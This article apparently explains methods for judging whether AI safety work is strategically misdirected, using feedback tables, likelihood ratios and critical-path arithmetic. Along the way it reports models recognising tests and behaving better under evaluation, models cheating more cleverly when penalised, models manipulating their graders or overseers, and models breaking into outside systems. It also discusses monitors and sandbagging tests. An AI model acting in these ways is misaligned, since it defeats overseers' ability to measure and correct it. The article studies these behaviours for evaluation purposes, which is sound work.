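# Methods for detecting strategically misdirected AI safety work

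## What strategic misdirection is and what would count as detecting it

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent large-scale harm from artificial intelligence, including harm from deliberate misuse, accidents, and the loss of human control over systems that pursue goals their developers never intended. Companies, universities, governments and charitable foundations pay for it. Much of it targets future harms from AI systems that do not yet exist. A team can therefore spend years on careful work, publish it and win praise for it without making anyone safer.

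AI safety work is strategically misdirected if people carry it out competently but it would not reduce the risk it targets, somebody else would have done it anyway, or it makes matters worse. The fault lies in the choice of what to work on, so doing the same work better does not fix it.

Poor execution is a different fault and needs a different remedy. *The Essence of Program Theory*, a textbook chapter on evaluating public programmes, illustrates the difference with an imaginary scheme that delivers seven apples a week to each participant to improve their health. If health does not improve, the apples may never have arrived, which is implementation failure. Or people may have eaten them and raised their vitamin C levels but fallen ill as often as before, which is theory failure, "done right but still did not work". An evaluator can tell these cases apart only by measuring the steps between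 sending the apples and participants' health at the end. The UK Government's central guidance on evaluation, the *Magenta Book* (2026), similarly distinguishes process evaluation, which examines whether staff are delivering a scheme as intended, from impact evaluation, which examines what changed and how much of the change the scheme caused.

In AI safety, a buggy experiment is an implementation failure, while a well-run experiment is a theory failure if no possible result would affect any developer's or government's decision.

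A sensible bet that fails is not strategic misdirection. Suppose a research method has a one in ten chance of working, a large benefit if it does, and no practical way to find out beforehand. It will fail nine times in ten, but a funder who backed it at a fair price made no strategic error. Whether a choice was misdirected depends on the odds when it was made, given what people knew or could have learned with reasonable effort. Those odds can change. If a decisive negative result arrives in the second year and the team carries on regardless, the third year's work is misdirected even though the first year's was not. A good outcome also does not prove that the plan was sound. In the apple scheme, health might improve although vitamin C levels stayed flat, which would mean that the programme succeeded by a path nobody had described.

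### Four forms of misdirection

*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman et al., 2026) sorts the reasons safety projects fail into wrong problem, wrong solution and poor execution. The first two are forms of misdirection, and the other forms are redundant work and harmful work.

Work on the wrong problem has little effect on the risk that motivates it. Brinkman and colleagues give the example of someone who researches AI fairness but believes the main danger is misalignment, meaning AI systems whose goals differ from what their developers intended. Whether work is misdirected depends on its aim, so the same research is well directed if the aim is fair lending decisions.

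A method can also be incapable of solving the right problem. A team that wants to catch AI models hiding their abilities might build a test that gives accurate results only when a model tries its best. Better engineering would make this test faster and more precise, but it still wouldn't catch a model that was hiding its abilities.

Some safety work would have been done anyway. For example, a charity might pay researchers to fix a chatbot fault that is driving away the developer's customers, and the developer's own staff fix it in the same month. Published research offers a rough guide to where this is likely. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed the safety research of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and analysed the companies' incentives to do more of it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues,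 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six universities. It found that corporate research concentrated on model alignment and pre-release testing, while attention to problems that appear after release, such as bias, had declined. An outsider who starts a project on pre-release testing therefore has more reason to worry about redundancy than one who studies systems in use. Paper counts miss unpublished work, though, and *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that such work probably leads separate safety teams to duplicate one another's efforts.

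Finally, some work raises the risk. For example, a team might fix the one visible fault that was delaying a model's release, while less visible faults remain. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, generalises this case. It calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back deployment while it is unsolved. Solving legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve illegible ones.

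Several commenters on the essay doubted that leaders wait at all. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". If companies release their models regardless, fixing a visible fault only improves the product. The essay also includes an objection, credited to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve the legible problems first to learn how to solve the others. Whether solving a legible problem does harm therefore depends on the case, chiefly on whether the problem was delaying a release.

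Even experienced people can be very unsure whether their work does more good than harm. In an interview that Brinkman and colleagues quote, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, puts the odds that his own work does more good than harm at worse than 51 to 49, though he still considers AI safety a high-impact field. He accepts that odds nearer 60 to 40 are more reasonable for people with narrower aims. This uncertainty is a reason to look for a specific mechanism of harm in one project rather than try to judge whether a whole career does more good than harm.

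A project can have several of these faults, and it helps to know which ones because the remedies differ. For example, a redundant project might need only a new topic, while a harmful one may need to stop.

### Routes, comparisons and early signs

A theory of change is the written chain of steps by which a piece of work should lead to lower risk. Somebody has to describe these steps before anyone can say that the chain is broken. Effective Thesis' *Creating a Theory of Change*, a guide for researchers, describes a theory of change as a step-by-step plan for achieving impact with a research project. The template in the Agile Initiative's *Our approach to Theory of change in research* (2026) runs from inputs and activities through outputs and outcomes to a goal and an impact, with the assumptions listed underneath. The step from outputs to outcomes deserves the most suspicion, because a researcher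 can produce outputs such as papers and datasets at will, while an outcome requires somebody else to act differently.

*Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future*, a blog post on planning safety work, gives an example from AI control, the study of how to get useful work out of AI systems without trusting them. A researcher finds a cheaper way to monitor such a system. A leading AI company hears of it and adopts it because it is cheap. The monitoring then lets the company use more capable systems before they become dangerous. Adoption is on the critical path, the set of steps that must succeed to reach the goal. If no company adopts the technique, its quality makes no difference. A conference talk about it is probably not on the critical path, since the company could hear of the technique in other ways. The story also assumes that companies pay attention to outside research, which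 the researcher does not control.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. If the company adopts the new monitoring technique in January but would have built an equally good one by July, the researcher's counterfactual impact is six months of earlier monitoring. The UK Government's *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex* explains that ordinary policy evaluation uses a group or period the policy did not affect to estimate what would have happened without it. AI safety work seldom has such a group, because there is only one set of leading companies and nobody can observe them both with and without a given paper.

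Because the final outcome may come years later or never, people rely on leading indicators, which are early observations they expect to predict it, such as a company engineer requesting the monitoring code. A leading indicator is only as good as its connection to the outcome, and in safety work that connection can break through what Brinkman and colleagues call hidden failure. They treat impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness, so a project with users, citations and funding, all signs of adoption, still has no impact if its effectiveness is zero. If its effectiveness is negative, every additional user makes things worse, and these signs of adoption then indicate harm.

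### Checks as diagnostic tests

A check can raise or lower the probability that a project is misdirected, as a blood test can for a disease, but no check can settle the question. Evaluators at the World Bank apply the same principle. They ask what observable traces each link in a theory of change should have left, look for those traces, and adjust their confidence in the theory accordingly. Detection here means finding evidence that shifts the probability of misdirection enough to change a decision while it can still be changed.

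The size of the shift depends on the likelihood ratio. For medical tests, *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) defines this as the probability of a test result in a person with the disease divided by the probability of the same result in a person without it. For misdirection, if 60% of misdirected projects and 30% of sound projects have a team that can't name anyone who would use its results, the likelihood ratio for that sign is 60 divided by 30, or 2.

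These percentages are invented, but they show how the arithmetic works. Take 100 projects, of which 20 are misdirected.

| | Misdirected projects | Sound projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 12 | 24 |
| Sign absent | 8 | 56 |

Of the 36 projects with the sign, 12 are misdirected, so seeing it raises the probability of misdirection from 20% to 33%. The other 24 are false alarms, and the 8 misdirected projects without the sign are misses. Among all 64 projects without the sign, the probability falls only to 12.5%.

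The same calculation can be done with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by a likelihood ratio of 2 gives odds of 1 to 2. Parikh and colleagues class ratios between 2 and 5 as a small increase in the likelihood of disease, and only those above 10 as a large and often conclusive one. Most signs of misdirection probably have ratios of 5 or less, and they become strong evidence only when combined.

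The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, applies one prostate cancer test, with a likelihood ratio of about 10, to two men. For an 80-year-old with an assumed 80% chance of cancer beforehand, a positive result raises the probability to about 97%. For a 25-year-old with an assumed chance of 0.5%, the same result raises it to less than 5%. Nobody has measured what share of AI safety projects are misdirected, so it is sensible to try several starting probabilities. With the invented sign above, a starting probability of 50% rises to 67%.

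Finding a sign can also be much stronger or weaker evidence than not finding it. *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (Befani, 2020) works through an attempt to show that one organisation's report influenced another's strategy, which is close to what a safety team might hope to show about a company's policy. Befani puts the chance of finding broadly similar content in the other organisation's documents at 95% if the influence was real and 50% if it was not. Finding similar content is therefore only weak evidence of influence, but failing to find it is ten times as probable without influence as with it. For large amounts of identical text, the chances are 50% and 5%, so finding such text multiplies the odds of influence by ten, while not finding it only cuts them roughly in half. Evaluators call the similarity check a hoop test, because a true claim should be able to jump through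 it, and they call the identical text a smoking gun. People who are fond of a project tend to look for smoking guns and neglect hoop tests.

Befani warns that evaluators who favour a theory underestimate both the probability of seeing the evidence if the theory is true and the probability of seeing it if the theory is false. A researcher who wants to believe in a project will tend to think that companies would never cite useless work, and also that good work often goes uncited for years. They will then treat a citation as proof that the project is useful, but won't count the lack of one against it.

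Doctors can establish a medical test's error rates by comparing its results with those of a more reliable test, but no such reference test exists for misdirected research, so every percentage is a judgement. Befani advises using ranges in such cases. If a sign of misdirection appears in 50% to 70% of misdirected projects and 20% to 40% of sound ones, it is 1.25 to 3.5 times as likely to appear in a misdirected project as in a sound one. Observing it would raise a starting probability of misdirection of 20% to between 24% and 47%. That range is wide, but it is enough to rule out both ignoring the sign and closing the project because of it alone.

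### What researchers, team leads and funders can see and change

Researchers know the details of their own work, such as which results took several attempts and which assumptions their group no longer discusses. They are well placed to notice that a method cannot do its job, and they can change the method or the question within days. However, they usually see little of what AI companies are doing in private, and they have a motive to defend their past work.

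Team leads can compare several projects, and they often hear from the people who are supposed to use the results. They can move staff, set a date for a decision or bring in a critic. But they also have salaries to pay, and finding that the team's main programme is redundant would create a problem for next year's budget.

Funders see many teams at once, so they are the most likely of the three to spot duplication or judge how often a certain kind of project produces nothing useful. They can stop paying or fund something different. However, they know little about any one project, and most of what they know comes from reports by people who want the grant renewed. The UK Government guidance names learning and accountability as the two main purposes of evaluation and notes that balancing them can be difficult. A grantee who expects to lose the grant by admitting doubt has good reason to hide it.

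A false alarm may end a researcher's promising line of work, while a miss may lead a funder to spend several more years of grants on misdirected work. At a 33% probability of misdirection, acting is worthwhile if a miss would do more than twice as much harm as a false alarm. Delaying the work by a month for an outside review will often meet that condition, but disbanding the team will usually require stronger evidence.

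## Working out what feedback a strategy will get, and when

As a first check, a team can fill in a feedback table before it starts work. For each step of its strategy, it writes down what it would see if the step succeeded, what it would see if the step failed, when it would find out, and what else could explain a good result. This takes an afternoon. The table gives almost no evidence about whether the strategy is right, but it helps the team work out how long it could be wrong without noticing and how much to trust good results.

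### Drawing up the table

The table below continues the earlier example of a researcher who finds a cheaper way to monitor AI systems. Here a team builds a monitor that reads an AI agent's actions and alerts staff to suspicious ones. The team hopes a leading company will use it on models too capable to trust. The dates are guesses, as a real team's would be.

| Step | What the team sees if it succeeds | What the team sees if it fails | When | What else could produce the good result |
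|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches sabotage by today's models | It flags most of the attacks that testers tell a model to attempt | It misses many attacks, or flags so much harmless work that staff ignore it | 1–3 months | The testers' attacks are easier to spot than real ones |
| A company adopts it | Engineers run it on their own agents | Engineers praise it but never install it | 6–18 months | The company was about to build its own |
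| Alerts change decisions | Staff stop an agent or fix a fault because of an alert | Alerts pile up unread | 1–2 years, if the company shares this | Staff would have found the fault anyway |
| It works on much stronger models that try to evade it | It flags real attempts, or stays silent because there are none | It stays silent while attempts succeed | Several years, perhaps only after harm | The models never tried anything |
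| Catastrophe becomes less likely | No catastrophe | Most probably no catastrophe for years, then perhaps one | Years or never | Models too weak to cause one, other safeguards, luck |

The column for failure should list what the team would probably see if the step had failed. It is the hardest column to fill in honestly, because people tend to write the opposite of success. In the last row that would be "a catastrophe", but even if the monitor is useless, the most likely observation next year is that nothing terrible happens. When the entries for failure and success match, as they nearly do in the last two rows, the team can't tell from the observation whether the step has worked.

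The date needs care too, because a failure can come to light months after it happens. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that a partner had misconfigured. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August 2026, while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's assessment of its own risks, highlights a gap in Anthropic's automated filters that the company didn't notice for eleven months. A team should therefore enter the date on which it would learn of a failure, and say who would have to look for it.

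### Why feedback is slow or misleading

The outcome that matters most may lie years away and can happen only once, whereas a weather forecaster gets a result every day and soon learns whether the method works. Suppose a safety strategy halves the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, an enormous success. Avoiding catastrophe would still be weak evidence that the strategy worked, because it would happen 90% of the time with this strategy and 80% of the time with a useless one, a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. It would take about 20 such worlds, all surviving, to reach the ratio of 10 that doctors treat as strong evidence. Forecasts over shorter periods are also unreliable. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and struggle to bound it even a few months ahead.

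Safety work also lacks a control group. Developers apply many safety methods to the same model at once, and each new model differs from the last in size and training as well as in safety work. If the new model behaves better, nobody can tell how much any one method helped. The long dispute over whether alignment research sped up AI persists partly because nobody can rerun those years without that research.

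Researchers in a laboratory can often create a comparison, but many have not. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports on a 2025 critique by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI found that many tests that place a model in a scenario to see whether it will secretly misbehave lacked hypotheses and control conditions. Researchers who run such tests reply that a shocking demonstration still establishes what a model can do. That is a fair defence, but such a demonstration doesn't help a team find out whether its fix worked.

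A prevented disaster looks the same as one that was never going to happen. Anthropic had its Mythos models, which are very good at finding security flaws in software, by February 2026, but it gave them only to selected partners until June so that defenders could act first. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says many companies secured their systems in that time, in a reply to a critic reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If so, the main benefit is that some attacks never happened.

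There would also have been no disaster if the models had been less useful to attackers than Anthropic feared. Mowshowitz recalls in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI also delayed releasing GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless. No disaster followed either delay, so the lack of one doesn't show whether a delay was needed. Better evidence would be a list of flaws that partners fixed before June and that attackers later tried to use. A team that wants such a list has to plan to collect it before the danger passes.

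AI capabilities and politics change while a team waits for feedback. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR judged that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the previous two. The factor of two is rough, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings. If it is about right, a team that planned a two-year project at the old pace would finish it facing the models it had expected after four years. If its technique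 then failed, the team would struggle to tell whether the idea was bad or would have worked on the weaker models it had planned for.

Political change can make a strategy look more successful than it was. Amodei writes in the same reply that when he called in June 2026 for the government to have power to block model releases, the idea was at or beyond the edge of acceptable opinion, and that opinion has moved since. Cotra describes how, over the same months, a wave of incidents involving misaligned models led both OpenAI and Anthropic to report slowing part of their training. A group that had spent the spring campaigning for either change would see what it wanted happen, but the incidents would explain the result at least as well as the campaign would.

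Finally, a strategy can change the outcome it predicts. A public warning may lead people to prevent the harm, which makes the warning look mistaken. This is a known problem in scoring forecasts. In AI training the effect is more direct. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Detected cheating would then fall whether the penalty worked or made matters worse. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing describes a related problem, with models, including its own, trying to manipulate the systems that grade or oversee them. The best protection is a measurement unaffected by the training, but the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5 below shows how hard that can be to get.

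### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was unlikely. Its reasons included that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from the kinds of misalignment that remained. Only the last two reflect well on Anthropic's safety work, because a model with bad goals and no safeguards would also be harmless if it were too weak to do damage.

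Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's verdict in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

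A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that safety work is effective until models are likely to be capable of causing one, and by then failure would be disastrous. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model capable of causing a catastrophe does so half the time if the safety work is useless and 5% of the time if it is effective. If there is only a 2% chance that this year's models are capable enough, the year passes safely 99% of the time with useless work and 99.9% of the time with effective work. Someone who began with 50% confidence in the work should end a safe year at 50.2%. If the chance that the models are capable enough is 80%, the year passes safely 60% of the time with useless work and 96% of the time with effective work, and a safe year should raise confidence from 50% to about 62%.

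METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also gave Claude Opus 4's limited capabilities as one reason for its view that risk was low. That reason is getting weaker. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its two 2026 reports. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A funder who read the series of low-risk verdicts as growing evidence of successful alignment work would be counting the same weak-model explanation several times.

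The detailed criticisms in the October review are better feedback than its verdict. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This should lower confidence in the monitoring, even though the overall verdict was favourable. The review was fairly brief, it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though METR says that the company redacted nothing and that no conclusions changed. The review is therefore stronger evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument than about the models.

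### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released in 2025, seemed at first to provide quick and excellent feedback. The company gave the model 100 artificial scenarios in which it could do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence before an audit. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on its tests, states that the model misbehaved in none of them. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11%.

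However, in more than 80% of the scenarios Sonnet 4.5 said it seemed to be in a test. It might have scored zero because it had better values or because it could tell that someone was watching. Excluding the runs in which it mentioned a test would not have shown which, since a model can recognise a test without saying so.

Anthropic's researchers therefore tried to suppress the recognition itself. They looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent ideas such as "fictional" or "being tested". They found some with a tool that breaks the activity down into interpretable features, and others by taking the difference in activity between paired sentences, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. They then reran the scenarios while pushing the model's activity away from one pattern at a time.

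Suppressing each of the 14 patterns the researchers tried made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave more. The rate of misbehaviour reached 8–9% at most, and for most patterns it was between 1% and 5% or stayed at zero. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen features equally strongly. Mentions of testing fell by less, and the model never misbehaved, which counters the objection that any strong interference makes a model behave badly.

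Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on some tests, but not all of it. The conclusion is reasonable, but the size of the remaining improvement is very uncertain. The suppression was only partial, so a model fully convinced that the scenario was real might have done worse. On the other hand, Anthropic compared the result with an ordinary Sonnet 4, whose 11% rate might also have risen if the same patterns had been suppressed. With 100 scenarios, the gap between 8% and 11% could also be chance. And the scenarios closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training, so even Sonnet 4.5's original rate of zero may partly reflect practice.

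Apollo Research, an outside non-profit that tests models for deception, met the same problem. It found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 deceived strategically in 0% of cases on its tests, against up to 12% for comparison models. But the model referred unambiguously to being evaluated 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1, and Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained the low rate. Mowshowitz's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* argues that test recognition was not the main cause, because the model also improved on parts of the evaluation where it had no way of knowing it was being tested. Those parts deserve the most weight, and the evidence as a whole supports a real improvement, though a smaller one than the drop from 11% to zero suggests.

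The episode also shows that a source of feedback can stop being useful. For its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic chose not to publish full results from a set of extreme scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder. In a passage from the system card quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, Anthropic says it did not trust the results to represent real behaviour because the model recognised the tests so often. A team whose table depends on a single test should ask what it would do if that test stopped working.

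### What fast feedback can establish

A team can get feedback on its strategy before the final outcome. Early steps on the critical path are often quick and cheap to test, and researchers can repeat the tests and add controls. For example, an experiment in the Sonnet 4.5 audit changed how people should read a safety result for a model that was about to be released.

The objection is right about the steps that a team can test on today's models. In the monitoring example, a team can learn within months whether its monitor catches current models, how many false alarms it raises, and whether engineers will put up with it. It can't learn as quickly whether the monitor will catch a much more capable model that knows about it. Anthropic lists a version of this problem among the limitations of its risk report, warning that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

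How much an early test result matters depends on whether it is a pass or a fail. Suppose a monitor that would work on much stronger models has a 90% chance of passing this year's tests, and one that would not work on those models has a 75% chance. If a team starts out 50% confident that its monitor will work on stronger models, a pass should raise that confidence to only about 55%, while a fail should lower it to about 29%. The early test is therefore a hoop test, useful mainly for stopping bad projects, and a team that reports only its passes leaves out the more informative results.

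Teams can narrow the gap by testing the same method on a series of increasingly capable models. If its success rate falls with each one, they have a warning years before the method matters most. A steady rate gives them some reason for confidence, though less if they expect a sudden jump in ability. Researchers can also use proxy tasks in place of problems that nobody can test yet. Evidence from ordinary use helps too, because models have less reason to suspect a test. During internal trials of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic checked about 10% of the model's actions in coding work and found no increase in worrying behaviour over earlier models. But ordinary coding seldom offers a tempting chance to do serious harm, so this evidence covers everyday conduct better than extreme cases.

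A team should redo its table at set dates and whenever a much stronger model appears. A new model can let the team test a row that had no feedback, or it can invalidate a test that used to work. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) similarly finds periodic company-wide risk assessments more promising for misalignment than checks on a single model at its public release.

A team using the table may also be tempted to favour work with quick results, because it is easier to defend to a funder. The team may drift towards studying today's models because they are measurable, and neglect the question that made the project worth doing. Slow feedback is a good reason to seek other evidence early but a poor reason to abandon a strategy, since many sound strategies have it too. If the most important step will produce no clear observation until after harm has occurred, the team should have outsiders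 examine the reasoning behind that step before it spends the first year's money.

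## Writing out the route to impact and finding its critical path

A feedback table takes the team's chain of steps as given. The next check is to write out that chain backwards from the goal and find the steps most likely to break it. A team can do this in a day or two, before spending any money on research.

### Working backwards from the goal

The team begins by stating its goal as an outcome an outsider could recognise. "No leading company releases a model with a dangerous ability that the model hid from testers" is specific enough, while "making AI safer" is too vague because almost any project could contribute to it. The team then works backwards from the goal, asking at each step what would have to happen just before it, until it reaches the task it plans to start next week.

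A team might want to build a test that exposes models that deliberately do badly when testers check them for dangerous abilities. The team can work backwards from the last step, where managers must hold back or restrict a model when testers report a hidden ability. For testers to report one, the company must have agreed to use the test, the testers must have had enough time and access to run it properly, and the test must work on a model far more capable than today's. Before any of that, the team has to show that the test works on current models.

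A team that plans forwards starts with a method it knows and asks what good the method might do, and it can nearly always think of something. Planning backwards forces the team to face steps it has no plan for, such as the managers' decision.

For each step, the team names who must act, as specifically as "the person who approves releases at this company" rather than "policymakers." The team also lists its load-bearing assumptions, which are beliefs about the world that must be true for the theory of change to work, and gives each one a date and an observation that would refute it. Finally, it marks the steps that nobody is working on. The entries below are invented.

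| Step | Who must act | Load-bearing assumption | What would refute it, and when | Who is working on it | Chance if earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test exposes hidden abilities in today's models | The team | Models trained to hide an ability behave like models that choose to | It misses most of the abilities another group has hidden in a model, by month 6 | The team | 0.8 |
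| A company adopts it | The company's head of testing | The company wants to know | No company has tried it by month 12 | The team, part-time | 0.5 |
| Testers run it properly before release | The company's release managers | Testing time survives launch deadlines | Testers get less than a week with each of the next two models | Nobody | 0.6 |
| It works on far more capable models | The team or its successors | Better models will not learn to defeat it | Its success rate falls with each new model over two years | Nobody | 0.3 |
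| Managers delay or restrict a model because of the result | The chief executive or a regulator | A warning can outweigh the cost of delay | Managers ignore the next comparable warning | A few policy groups | 0.7 |

A team that had planned to spend all its time on the first row would now see two rows that nobody is working on. Leaving a row empty is sometimes fine because some work can wait, but the team should be able to say who will do it and why they would want to.

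To check whether a step is on the critical path, the team can cross it out and see whether the goal is still reachable. If it is, as with the conference talk in the monitoring example, the step is not on the critical path.

Writing the chain as a story can reveal gaps that a table hides. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls this "scenario scrutiny" and told Lawfare that many plans turn out not to work when people think through how they would be carried out. His group applied the method at length in *AI 2040*, a step-by-step recommendation in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* suggests using that scenario as a minimum standard. For instance, a reader who sees a politician's proposal to ban data centres should ask whether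 the politician has any vision of where AI development will end up.

A detailed story is useful for finding missing steps, but its detail is not evidence that it will come true, because each added detail could turn out differently.

### Multiplying the chances

Each number in the table's last column is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier ones have. Multiplying them gives the chance that the whole route works: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.050, or about 5%. A route with a 5% chance of preventing a disaster can still be well worth pursuing.

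The calculation is more useful for comparing steps. If the team could raise the chance that its test works on far more capable models from 0.3 to 0.4, the total would rise from 0.050 to 0.067. Raising the chance of success on today's models from 0.8 to 0.9 would increase the total only to 0.057, and even certain success there would increase it only to 0.063.

An extra 0.1 is worth more at a weak step because it is a larger proportional gain. It raises 0.3 by a third but 0.8 by only an eighth. The team should work on the weakest step unless an extra 0.1 there takes more than about 2.7 times as much effort as it would at the strongest. Sometimes it does take more, since a step may be weak because nobody knows how to improve it. But teams also neglect weak steps because they would rather do what they are good at.

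These products can mislead badly, often because people estimate each step separately and ignore what the steps have in common. Suppose adoption, proper testing and the managers' willingness to act each have a 50% chance. Multiplying them as if they were independent gives 12.5%. But all three depend on whether the company's leaders take the risk seriously. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they do, and that each step succeeds 90% of the time if they do and 10% if they don't. Each step still has a 50% chance on its own, but all three succeed together 36.5% of the time, almost three times the first estimate.

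The connection can also work against the team. A test thorough enough to catch a very capable model might take weeks to run, which would make companies less willing to adopt it.

A single chain also leaves out alternative routes. If the company refuses the test, a government might require it. A 20% chance of that would raise the adoption step from 0.5 to 0.6 and the total from 0.050 to 0.060, if the later steps were just as likely to succeed when the test was mandatory.

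Listing too many steps can make any plan look hopeless. The team gave adoption a chance of 0.5. If it split adoption into hearing about the test, trying it, liking the results, finding the money and installing it, and cautiously gave each step 0.8, its estimate would fall to 0.33, although nothing about the company had changed. Some of those steps probably have a chance of 0.95 or more once the earlier ones have succeeded, but people hesitate to write such high numbers. The remedy is to estimate the overall chance directly as well and, if the two answers differ, work out which is wrong. Leaving out a difficult step makes a plan look too promising, and people who are fond of a project are more likely to make that mistake.

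Even without these errors, the inputs are guesses. If the 0.3 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6, the total could be anything from 1.7% to 10%. The test's performance on stronger models would still be the weakest step across most of that range, so the team can have some confidence about which step to examine first. But such totals are too imprecise for choosing between a project at 4% and another at 6%. The total is also only the chance that the route works, and doesn't account for the fact that somebody else might have built the same test anyway.

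### A plan from 2024, reviewed in 2026

*Have we already lost?*, a series of essays posted on LessWrong in April 2026, applies much of this procedure to a whole strategy. Its author helped write the original proposal for what are now called frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. The series describes a plan for surviving the arrival of very powerful AI, as the author understood it in mid-2024, and then reviews what happened to the plan.

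The first step of the plan was to gain time. Companies would promise to pause if tests found dangerous capabilities, and governments might set limits that no developer could cross. A less favoured option was for one careful company to get many months ahead of its rivals and then use that lead to work on safety.

Researchers would also develop AI systems strong enough to help with research but not too strong to manage. They could improvise methods for keeping these systems safe, since the methods would only have to work on models that made researchers two or three times as productive, not on superintelligence.

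Finally, in the time they had gained, people would use the AI systems to find technical and policy solutions for superintelligence. The author thought this part of the plan had received the least effort and that many people hoped to improvise it.

The plan rested on four main assumptions:

- Nobody could halt AI development soon, but companies would agree to pause if the danger became clear.
- Human researchers had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without help from AI.
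- They could get a lot of useful work out of fairly weak AI systems.
- They could describe the remaining problems precisely enough for AI to work on them, even if AI was only good at tasks whose results are easy to check.

The assumption about pauses fared worst. By April 2026 the author thought companies' voluntary commitments were unlikely to hold. The American government had also become openly hostile to AI safety, and it had made international agreements harder to reach by antagonising its allies.

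However, the less favoured way of buying time had become more plausible. In 2024 many people thought that Anthropic lagged behind OpenAI and doubted that it could keep up with less computing power. *Have we already lost?* notes that by 2026 Anthropic's best models were widely considered competitive with OpenAI's, while some developers with more computing power were struggling. A single chain leaves out this kind of alternative route. But being competitive with a rival is still far from leading it by many months.

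The author found other political grounds for hope. The American public remained sceptical of AI, mostly because of jobs and electricity use, and most government safety institutes and company safety teams still existed. The author also thought that European governments had become more willing to act against the United States. A commenter asked what a European leader could do to slow an American company. The commenter's own suggestion, that the Netherlands could withhold the equipment chip factories need, is the kind of answer the "who must act" column requires.

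The assumption that researchers would need AI's help held up. Several ambitious research programmes that aimed to solve large parts of the problem had continued without any massive success. The series counts this as a reason for pessimism, which it is for the goal, but it also supports the plan's assumption that human researchers would not solve the problem alone in time. The time available also seemed to be shrinking. The length of the tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, had kept growing exponentially, and the author could no longer rule out almost complete automation of coding by 2028.

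The best news was about getting useful work out of AI. Improvised safety methods had kept working on more capable models than some people expected. Models were still bad at acting covertly without much prompting, and the reasoning that some of them wrote out before answering remained fairly honest. The author had seen no deliberate sabotage of a company's work. This verdict has held up less well than the others. The wave of incidents that Cotra describes came later in 2026, and METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities.

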